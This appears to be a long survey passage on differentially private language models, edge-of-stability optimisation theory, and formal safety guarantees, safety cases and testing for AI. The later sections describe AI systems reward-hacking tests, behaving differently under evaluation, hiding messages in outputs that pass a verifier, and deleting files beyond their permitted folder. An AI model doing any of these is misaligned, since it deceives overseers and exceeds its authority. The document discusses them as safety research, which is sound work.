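| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

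Google's team estimates that privately trained models are about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. But the low score on factual questions is expected, because a private model can learn little from a fact that appears in only one sequence. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) treats invented statements as a related drawback.

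The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the passage. They detected no exact or near copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model produced some. This test can miss copies, while the proved bound also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

The privacy guarantee applies to one sequence, not to one person or one fact. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If information appears in ten sequences, the simplest general bound multiplies ε by ten, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of almost 500 million.

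Differential privacy also restores weaker forms of the other guarantees. Guo and colleagues note that a private model already meets their standard for deleting a single example, with no change to its weights. It also generalises in a limited sense. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and replacing an example satisfies the (ε, δ) condition, the swap argument shows that the expected loss on new data is at most e^ε times the expected training loss, plus δ. For an expected training loss of 0.2 and negligible δ, this bound is about 0.22 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 2 it is 1.48, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

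## Convex theory compared with the training of large networks, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can compare the predictions of convex theory with the training of large networks, although no theorem about convex functions covers that training. Two such comparisons since 2021 had surprising results. Networks keep improving at levels of sharpness where the theory of smooth functions no longer guarantees progress. Also, a bound for convex functions with corners closely matches the loss curves of language models.

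### The limit on the step size

On the quadratic ½sx², which has curvature s everywhere, gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηs at each step. If s exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. On a quadratic with several variables, the same happens along every eigenvector of the Hessian whose eigenvalue exceeds 2/η.

The theory of smooth functions has a corresponding condition. If no curvature exceeds L, a step of size η lowers the objective by at least

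η(1 − ηL/2)‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient. This guaranteed drop is positive for L below 2/η and zero at L = 2/η. The obvious explanation for successful training would therefore be that a network's sharpness stays below 2/η throughout.

When an objective has many minima, the limit also affects where gradient descent can settle. At its minima, the earlier example (uv − 1)² has sharpness 2(u² + v²). For η = 0.3 the limit is about 6.67. The minimum (1, 1) has sharpness 4 and is stable, while (2, 0.5) has sharpness 8.5 and is not. A run that starts close to (2, 0.5) moves away from it:

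| Step | u | v | Loss | u² − v² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0.0004 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.71 |
| 9 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 1.49 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| 18 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.00002 | 1.53 |

The loss rises more than a thousandfold before it falls again, and the run converges to a minimum near (1.42, 0.70) with a sharpness of about 5.0. The last column shows why the run ends there. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − 4η²(uv − 1)². With very small steps this factor is almost 1, and the run would end near (2, 0.5). At η = 0.3, the product uv jumps back and forth across 1, which reduces u² − v². Minima with a smaller difference between u² and v² have lower sharpness, so the instability drives the run towards stable minima.

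### The edge of stability

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of neural networks during training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They computed each gradient from all the training examples, so the steps involved no randomness. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered around that value, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones.

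Lowering the step size in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start to rise again, and it stopped only at the new, higher limit. The sharpness of these networks therefore depends on the step size, which undermines the usual way of applying the theory of smooth functions, where one first finds L and then chooses a step size below 2/L.

In one run, a small vision transformer was trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with step size 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. Its sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then oscillated more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature, until the loss rose. On a quadratic they would have diverged, but here the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. The sharpness then rose again and the cycle repeated.

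Alex Damian and colleagues explained the sudden drop in 2023. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, q the direction of greatest curvature, x the current displacement along q, and S the sharpness at w̄. The gradient at w̄ + xq is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSq + ½x²∇S(w̄),

where L now stands for the loss. The term xSq changes sign with x and produces the jumps. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of the centre, so every step against the gradient also lowers the sharpness a little, and the effect grows with the square of the displacement. Theories based on a quadratic approximation miss this term because it comes from the third derivatives of the loss.

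The (uv − 1)² example has the same mechanism, but its final sharpness of 5.0 is well below the limit of 6.67. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such a gap is common in well-understood non-convex problems, whereas the sharpness of networks ends just below 2/η. They constructed a simple function whose sharpness also ends just below 2/η, and rigorously analysed its behaviour in a large region around the minima.

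### Central flows

With several directions at the limit, the jumps interact and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled only the smoothed path of a run. Over an oscillation, x averages to zero and x² to some positive number σ². If only one direction is at the limit, the smoothed path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

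where t counts the steps. As long as the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero, and the equation describes gradient descent with very small steps. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, only one value of σ² keeps it there:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

Inserting this value removes the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness further. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting path the central flow. On a range of practical networks, it stayed close to the real run while the small-step path drifted away, and σ² matched the measured size of the jumps. The loss falls steadily along the central flow. The jumps add to the real loss, so a temporary rise need not mean that training has undone earlier progress.

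The group also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients, and showed that RMSProp moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. All these derivations are informal and assume that each gradient uses the full training set. They rely on experiments to establish that the sharpness stays at 2/η, and they do not explain why it rises.

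Several papers of 2026 supply some of the missing theory. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, asks in what limit the central flow would be exact. Letting η shrink to zero is no use, because 2/η then grows without bound and the run never reaches the edge. Berthier instead writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a valley with steep sides and a level floor, and εh is a weak slope that drives the run along the floor. One of his examples is

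f(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y).

The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, and the curvature across it is y. Each step changes y by η(ε − x²/2). With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y rises by about 0.003 per step while x is close to zero, so the valley gets steeper. When y passes 6.67, x starts to jump from side to side. Once x² averages 0.02, with x landing about 0.14 to either side of the floor, the average change in y is zero and y stays near 6.67.

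The example has three timescales. The jumps change sign at every step, the sharpness fluctuates over roughly 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001 these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε tends to zero, the timescales separate and gradient descent approaches the central flow.

Berthier does not present this as a theorem. His method matches terms of equal size in ε but does not bound the terms it leaves out. It also assumes that the limiting path stays at or below a sharpness of 2/η, which can fail. If the example lacks the term −εx, x shrinks almost to zero while y is below the limit. This leaves hardly any oscillation to amplify, so y climbs far beyond 6.67, and when the jumps begin, they are so large that the run diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some small disturbance across the valley, such as noise or rounding errors.

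Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, avoids assuming that the sharpness stays at the limit. His model has separate equations for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. If time advances by η per step, the last of these is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

The oscillation grows when the sharpness is above 2/η, where η is the step size, and shrinks when it is below. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, which lowers the sharpness when the oscillation is large. Together, the equations for the oscillation and its centre bring the sharpness to 2/η. They also reproduce the loss spikes that appear when a run first reaches the edge of stability, whereas the central flow smooths these spikes out.

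Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two points,

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

The function's gradient is zero exactly when a gradient descent step from w leads to w′ and a step from w′ leads back to w, so its critical points correspond to the resting points and two-step cycles of gradient descent. Regis and Chewi use the function to derive the central flow and a more detailed model, rod flow, which also tracks the fluctuations in sharpness. They extend both models to Adam, and in their experiments both closely followed the actual training runs.

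These models predict a run's path but do not bound how low its loss will go. They also require a lot of computation, because they need derivatives of the loss all along the path. Marion's method, one of the less demanding ones, takes about three times as much computation as the gradient descent it describes.

### A convex bound that resembles real loss curves

Practitioners change the step size during training according to a schedule. The cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it briefly, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it to zero in a final phase called the cooldown, during which the loss drops abruptly. Practitioners found these schedules mostly by trial and error.

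Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared real loss curves with a bound that Aaron Defazio and colleagues had published in 2023. The bound holds for convex functions that may have corners and for gradients that are correct on average. Let the step size at step t be γa_t, where a_t is the schedule and γ the base step size. As before, D is the distance from the start to the minimum, and G limits the length of the gradient. Write A_k for the sum a_k + … + a_T, and B_k for the same sum with each a_t squared. The expected gap at the last point is then at most

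D²/(2γA₁) + γG²B₁/(2A₁) + (γG²/2) × the sum of a_kB_k/(A_kA_{k+1}) for k = 1 to T − 1.

The D² term accounts for starting far from the minimum, and it shrinks as the steps add up. The B₁/A₁ term accounts for overshooting. Together they bound the gap at the average of the points, as in the proof for functions with corners. The long sum is the extra term needed to bound the gap at the last point, which is the one practitioners normally keep.

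For 10,000 steps and the best γ for each schedule, the bound gives roughly these values:

| Schedule | Bound, in units of DG/√T | Best γ, in units of D/(G√T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Constant, with a linear cooldown over the last 20% | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| Cosine | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| Linear decrease from start to finish | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The value for a constant step size, 3.3 here, contains a logarithm of T, so it grows slowly with the number of steps, while the values for the other three schedules have no such logarithm. With a constant step size, a run can keep jumping across a corner, as the earlier run on |w| did. The jumps shrink and the loss drops if the step size falls to zero.

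Schaipp and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter language model with the AdamW optimiser. For both the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, and for several training lengths, the loss on held-out text had nearly the same shape as the bound, including the abrupt drop. The drop also appeared on a convex problem with two variables, so it does not require any feature specific to networks. Other researchers had attributed the drop to the shape of a network's loss surface. The resemblance depends on using the bound for the last point, since a standard bound on the best point so far gives curves of a different shape.

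According to the bound, the best base step size is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the training length, so a run four times as long needs half the step size. The best base step size should also be about twice as large for the cosine schedule as for warmup-stable-decay, which agrees with earlier experiments. The evidence on training length is less uniform. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) lists published fits in which the best step size falls like 1/T^α, with α between 0.125 and 0.70, compared with 0.5 in the convex bound. Other published rules do not depend on T.

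Nobody knows D and G for a language model, but they enter the best γ only through the ratio D/G. This ratio cancels when one compares two schedules or two training lengths. Schaipp and colleagues used this for practical predictions:

- **Changing the schedule.** Suppose a developer has found the best step size for a 20% cooldown. The theory gives a value about twice as large for a linear decrease over the whole run. Experiments on a model with 124 million parameters matched this almost perfectly, and the linear schedule lowered the final loss from 2.9660 to 2.9535.
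- **Extending a run.** To continue a run of 50,000 steps to 100,000, the theory recommends multiplying the step size by 0.525 for the additional steps. For 200,000 steps the factor is 0.375. Compared with leaving the step size unchanged, this lowered the loss by about 0.01. Getting the same improvement from more training would have taken 6% more steps in the shorter case and about 7% more in the longer one.

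Schaipp and colleagues say that they cannot explain why convex theory fits so well. Their bound is for plain stochastic gradient descent, while most of the experiments used AdamW. The edge of stability does not contradict the proof for functions with corners, because that proof assumes a limit on the length of the gradient but none on curvature. The proof does not apply to large networks because their losses are not convex.

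### Extrapolation with fitted constants

Bu and colleagues turned the bound into a formula for predicting the loss by keeping its dependence on the step sizes and replacing D, G and the minimum loss with constants fitted to data. For an image classifier and the language model GPT-2, they fitted the constants on half of the training steps and predicted the loss for the other half. The predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95). One of the schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, and the formula reproduced the resulting waves in the loss.

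For the end of a run, the formula becomes simpler. If the schedule is one that avoids the logarithm, and the base step size is a fixed number divided by √T, then

final loss ≈ L∞ + Q/√T,

where L∞ and Q are fitted constants. Bu and colleagues applied this to published results for the Chinchilla language models. For the model with two billion parameters, their fit is 2.178 + 36,200/√(number of training tokens). It gives 2.36 for 40 billion tokens and 2.27 for 160 billion. The measured losses for this model all lie within 1% of the fit.

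Bu and colleagues also ran 240 experiments of their own, with models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters and runs of 100 to 500,000 steps. The relation became reliable after about 2,500 steps, and they report that it extrapolates to runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger. The best step size carries over between model sizes, and they used the one they found on the smallest model for the larger ones. L∞ and Q still depend on model size.

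The high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because loss curves are usually smooth and falling, and a formula with two or three adjustable constants can fit many such curves. For the largest Chinchilla model, which has 12.6 billion parameters, the fit has an R² of 1.000 but rests on only three training lengths. The fitted L∞ for this model is 2.053, compared with 2.016 for a model with 3.0 billion parameters. Taken literally, this means the smaller model would reach a lower loss if both had unlimited data, which is hard to believe. The extrapolation to much longer runs is more convincing, because it tests the formula outside the range used for the initial fit. Even there, when a model severely overfitted its training data, the formula predicted the training loss but not the loss on new data.

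### Predictions and guarantees

In the original theorem, D and G have definite meanings. If the objective is convex and both values are correct, the expected gap cannot exceed the bound on any problem, tested or not. Bu and colleagues explicitly give up these meanings and use whatever constants make the curve fit. Their L∞ is the loss that long runs approach, which need not be the lowest possible loss. A new run that ended far above the curve would not contradict any theorem. The reason to trust the formula is its record on earlier runs, which is most informative about similar models, data and optimisers.

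An estimate that is usually good but occasionally wrong is enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether a longer training run is worth its cost. A proved bound may be less useful for this decision because it must hold even for the worst convex problem with the same D and G.

A correct forecast of the loss also doesn't determine most of a language model's behaviour, because the loss is an average over many tokens. If a change in training raises the loss on one token in a million from 0 to 20, so that the model gets an important answer badly wrong, the average rises by only 0.00002. This is 500 times smaller than the gain of 0.01 from the better step sizes. The hundred BERT models described earlier are a real example of large differences despite similar averages.

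### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues regard the edge of stability and the regularities in loss curves as early laws, comparable to Kepler's laws or Hooke's law, of a future science they call learning mechanics. Because networks perform better than classical guarantees can explain, they want theorists to concentrate on predicting what real networks do and checking the predictions numerically. They accept assumptions made for convenience for a while, but think the theory should eventually derive them from the basic equations of training.

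Simon and colleagues also respond to reasons for doubting that such a theory is possible, including the objection that networks are black boxes. They answer that researchers know the exact equations of training and can record every weight and gradient, which few other sciences can match. They see complexity as the real obstacle, but one that physics has dealt with before. Statistical mechanics, for example, describes a gas without following each particle.

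Another doubt is whether engineers need the theory at all, since they have built powerful networks largely by trial and error. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in daily practice. Like LeCun, they cite the steam engine, but they stress that thermodynamics, which came later, explained much more than engines. They add that theory already helps developers divide computation between model size and data, and transfer settings from small models to large ones.

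The safety benefits they hope for are further off. They expect governments will have to regulate AI in some form, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the important variables in a large model could support oversight and control. It could also give mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, a foundation like the one physics gives biology.

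The successes in this section are still some way from that goal, since they concern sharpness, average loss and step sizes. Oversight would need similar predictions about what a network represents internally and how it behaves, which Simon and colleagues include among their aims. They also expect the theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of ordinary training. These failures may matter more for safety, because someone who plants harmful examples in the training data is deliberately creating a special case.

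## Safety arguments for the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

If training a large language model were a convex problem, gradient descent would reach the lowest possible value of the objective, and a duality gap could prove it. If the objective were strongly convex, two training runs would also give nearly the same model. But developers would still have to choose the objective and the data, and people would still use the model in situations that the data did not cover.

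### A rating model with two weights

A regression with two weights can separate these problems. The model predicts how people will rate answers, and a developer uses the predictions to decide which answers to show. The feature x₁ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. x₂ is 1 for an answer that sounds confident and −1 for one that sounds hesitant. The predicted rating is a·x₁ + b·x₂.

In the first 100 training examples, every correct answer sounds confident and every wrong answer sounds hesitant. The raters give 1 to the correct answers and −1 to the wrong ones. The developer may then add ten answers that are wrong but sound confident. Careful raters give these −1, while raters who trust the tone give them 1. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 has these results:

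| Training data | Weights (a, b) | Predicted rating of a confident wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first 100 answers | (½, ½) | 0 |
| With ten more, careful raters | (1, 0) | −1 |
| With ten more, raters who trust the tone | (0, 1) | 1 |

All three problems are convex, and training reaches zero error in each. As in the earlier example with two features that are always equal, the first 100 answers do not determine the rating of a confident wrong answer, so the prediction of 0 comes from the starting point. In the other two cases the objective is strongly convex, so the result is the same from every starting point. With the raters who trust the tone, the model also perfectly predicts new ratings by the same people. The guarantees about optimisation and new data both hold, but the developer shows confident mistakes as readily as correct answers.

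Training for longer makes this last model worse. The 100 original answers quickly bring a + b close to 1, but only the ten additional ones affect b − a, which is the predicted rating of a confident wrong answer. If the objective is the mean squared error and the steps are very small, that rating is 0.30 at time 1 and 0.97 at time 10, where time is the number of steps times the step size. Stopping early would have given a higher training error but a less harmful model.

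Without convexity, training can also fail in a different way. Suppose we replace a with the product u₁v₁ and b with u₂v₂, and train on the careful ratings. If u₁ and v₁ both start at 0, their gradients are 0 and a never changes. The weight b then settles at about 0.82, so the model predicts 0.82 for a confident wrong answer, although the raters gave every such answer −1. The convex version would have learned −1. In this example, a small random change to u₁ and v₁ is enough for training to leave the saddle point, but no such change would help the model that learned from the misled raters.

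If training a large model were a convex problem, it could not get stuck at a poor solution. Strong convexity would also remove most of the variation between training runs. Neither property would correct an objective that rewards the wrong thing or guarantee how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They would not prevent adversarial attacks either, since small changes to an input can fool even linear classifiers. A perfectly optimised model could still give accurate help to someone planning an attack.

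### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues proposed a family of approaches that they called Guaranteed Safe AI. The group included Christian Szegedy, who had helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who had worked on the network verifier Reluplex. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world.
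- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, explains that a powerful AI system's outputs would have to pass the verifier before they could affect the world. This avoids the limits of network verifiers, because nobody has to prove anything about the weights.

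In a one-variable control system, for example, the next state is Ax + u + w, where x is the state, u the control input and w the noise. In the world model, A lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and w between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification requires x to stay between −1 and 1. A neural network proposes u, which the machinery limits to a magnitude of 0.3.

The verifier should accept a proposal only if the next state is certain to lie between −⅔ and ⅔. From there a simple backup controller can always keep the state in that range, since 1.3 × ⅔ − 0.3 + 0.1 = ⅔. Checking only that the next state lies between −1 and 1 would not be enough. From x = 0.5, the proposal u = 0.1 could lead to 0.85, which is within those limits, but in the worst case the following states would be about 0.91, 0.98 and 1.07, even with the control pushing back as hard as it can. From the same state, the proposal u = −0.1 passes, because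 it leads to a state between 0.35 and 0.65. When a proposal fails, the backup controller acts instead.

If the world model is right and the state starts in this range, the state stays there forever, whatever the network proposes. The verifier only has to check one step ahead. The proposal's co-author describes a similar design, the black-box simplex architecture, in reply to the objection that proofs will cover only short periods. A short proof can be enough if it shows that a backup can still recover.

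### Criticisms and replies

The example also illustrates the most common criticism, that a proof can be correct while its world model is wrong. If A is really 2.0, the accepted proposal u = −0.1 takes the state from 0.5 to about 0.9. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any proof about the physical world is really about a simplified description of it. For instance, engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

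The co-author replies that a world model has to be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true, but need not be exact. For example, "The temperature stays below 50" can be true without predicting the temperature. In the control example, a model that allowed A to lie anywhere between 1.1 and 2.0 would have been sound but much less useful. With a control limit of 0.3, the backup could then guarantee recovery only for states up to 0.2 in size, and the verifier would have to reject most proposals from outside that range.

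A second reply is that a monitor can compare the real system with the world model and switch to the backup when they disagree. This helps only if the system can still recover after the first disagreement, which depends on the true dynamics. In the example, the monitor would detect at once that 0.9 lies outside the predicted range, but even the strongest control available would bring the next state to about 1.5, so the backup would come too late.

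Biology is the most disputed application. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested requiring proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe. Dickson objects that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers such a proof far beyond present science.

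The co-author answers that a cautious test could be much simpler. It would compare each protein of a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. The co-author admits that the test is too hard for current methods. It would also miss harms that don't involve a virus entering a cell, such as Dickson's example of DNA inserted directly into cells. A reader who commented on Dickson's essay points out that some of the proposals were narrower, such as machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requirement is much easier to write down, but it does not protect against new pathogens.

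Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly chosen inputs. He says he likes formal verification, but he has two more general objections. First, he considers the weights of even a small language model far too numerous to verify, particularly because real computers round their numbers. Checking outputs instead of weights largely avoids this objection. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that they match reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

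The co-author argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. That is an advantage when the assumptions are few enough to check, but less so when the world model describes a whole economy.

Another objection is that a clever AI system could hide a harmful message in an output that passes verification. If 1,024 answers would pass, the system's choice among them could convey ten bits of information. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the output is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

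Dickson and the co-author disagree less than they seem to on some points. Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero, but the co-author says it doesn't promise "100% safety". A proof could instead establish that a harmful event has at most a 1% probability according to the world model. The co-author also accepts that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify safety formally for open-ended language. This concession is important because the most widely used AI systems are chatbots. The co-author replies that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage that rogue people or AI systems could do.

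### Formal verification with AI in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", which has the same role as the verifier in the control example.

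Dalrymple changed his plans in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the skills that the programme was meant to develop in a specialised system. ARIA cancelled work on that system and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which sets out the revised plan, the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. It still aims at physical systems, where it relies partly on the idea behind Lyapunov functions: an AI system searches for a certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. Ammann expects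 that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

Dalrymple gives another reason to develop such tools. AI companies can reward a model for writing code that passes tests, but the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. A proof checker covers every case, so it is much harder to exploit. In terms of the rating model, this replaces raters who can be misled with one that never makes a mistake. If the specification is wrong, however, training rewards code that provably does the wrong thing.

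Software verification has become faster. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The agents found no new flaws, but when researchers gave them older versions with known flaws, they identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not succeed. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. It built on earlier verification work, and people reviewed the key stages. The US defence research agency DARPA started a related programme, CLARA, which aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning whose proofs can be checked (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

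These projects prove properties of ordinary software and of systems with a known mathematical description. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way to extend such proofs to trained networks. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into a short program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program, which can then replace the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has a comparable program for what a large language model does. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the mathematical limits of safety guarantees among the open challenges for language models.

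### Are trained networks nearly linear inside?

If large networks were simple enough inside, engineers might control them without such a program. The essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* proposes that they are. Its claim is about activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while processing an input. A concept such as "wearing sunglasses" would correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and adding that direction would add the concept. The essay does not claim that a network's output is a linear function of its input, which is clearly false.

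The essay offers circumstantial evidence of several kinds:

- In some image generators, moving along one direction gives a face sunglasses or longer hair.
- Removing a few directions from a network's activations often removes a concept.
- Averaging the weights of models that developers fine-tuned from the same starting point often gives a working model.
- Simple linear classifiers can read a good deal of information from activations, perhaps even whether a statement is true.

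The third observation is about weights and the others are about activations, so they do not all support the same claim. Averaging weights can also fail badly. In the two-layer network u·v·x, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example, but their average, (0, 0), does not. The author later estimated that networks are about "90% linear" in how they represent features, and called the number uncalibrated.

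As evidence against the essay, readers cited an experiment in which researchers tried to erase a concept from a model's representations with nonlinear methods, but other nonlinear methods could still recover it. Vyas and colleagues found that a network's kernel keeps changing during training, which also counts against one of the essay's suggested explanations, that large networks stay close to their linear approximation. The author raises perhaps the most serious doubt, that researchers who look with linear tools will find linear features and miss the rest. If developers then train models to appear harmless when examined with those tools, the harmful behaviour may move into representations that the tools cannot detect.

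The most common of these tools is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, for instance to detect false statements. Training a probe with the logistic loss and a ridge penalty is a convex problem with a single best solution, but this guarantee covers only how well the probe fits its training data.

Two small cases show the difference. In the first, a unit is active exactly when a statement is false, but the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. A probe detects false statements perfectly, although the network never uses the information. In the second, two units h₁ and h₂ are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and a statement is false when exactly one unit is active. This is XOR, so the best logistic probe gives every statement a probability of one half. Yet the next layer can compute

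max(0, h₁ + h₂) − 2·max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1),

which is 1 for false statements and 0 for true ones. The network can act on the information, and convexity proves that no linear probe does better than the useless one.

A network therefore may not use the information a successful probe finds, and it may contain information that a probe fails to find. Researchers can test whether the network uses what a probe finds by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. This experiment covers only particular inputs, and the probe's convexity provides no guarantee about the result. Probes can also learn the wrong feature, as the rating model did. If every false statement in the training data is oddly worded, the probe may detect odd wording rather than falsehood.

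### Safety cases and tests

Without proofs, developers rely on structured arguments and tests. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reconsiders their foundations for the most capable AI models. One published template uses the argument that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack if it fails at tasks the attack would require. This argument depends on testers getting the model's best performance, and it no longer works once the model can do the tasks.

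Developers also publish system cards, which report a model's test results and the developer's judgement of its risks. For example, a developer may find that a model gives useful answers about dangerous viruses and still judge that the model would not enable anyone to make a new weapon. Experts can dispute such a judgement by weighing the evidence differently, but they can dispute a proof only by questioning its assumptions or finding an error in its steps.

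Testing can also bound a model's failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of tasks, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This bound doesn't require convexity or knowledge of the model's weights. But at a million tasks a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

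The bound also assumes that the tests are drawn from the same source as the tasks in use. If some tasks are up to 20 times as common in use as in testing, the bound rises to 2%. There is no bound for kinds of task that the tests never included, or for a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves differently when tested. An attacker can also search for a single prompt that causes a failure, even one so rare in ordinary use that it hardly affects the average failure rate.

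A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because one failure proves that the behaviour is possible. For example, a model that is allowed to edit files in one folder might delete files in another during a test. A forecast of the model's average loss would not have revealed this behaviour. The test result alone does not show whether training rewarded the model for exceeding its authority or left its behaviour in such situations undetermined, and either could have happened even if the training problem had been convex.

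After finding a failure, developers usually change the model and test it again. Reusing the same tests weakens the evidence, because a model may pass by luck if developers try enough versions. If developers choose 100 candidate models before testing, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a model that passes all 3,000 tests rises from 0.1% to about 0.25%. If they use the failed tests to train the next version, this bound no longer applies, and they need new tests.
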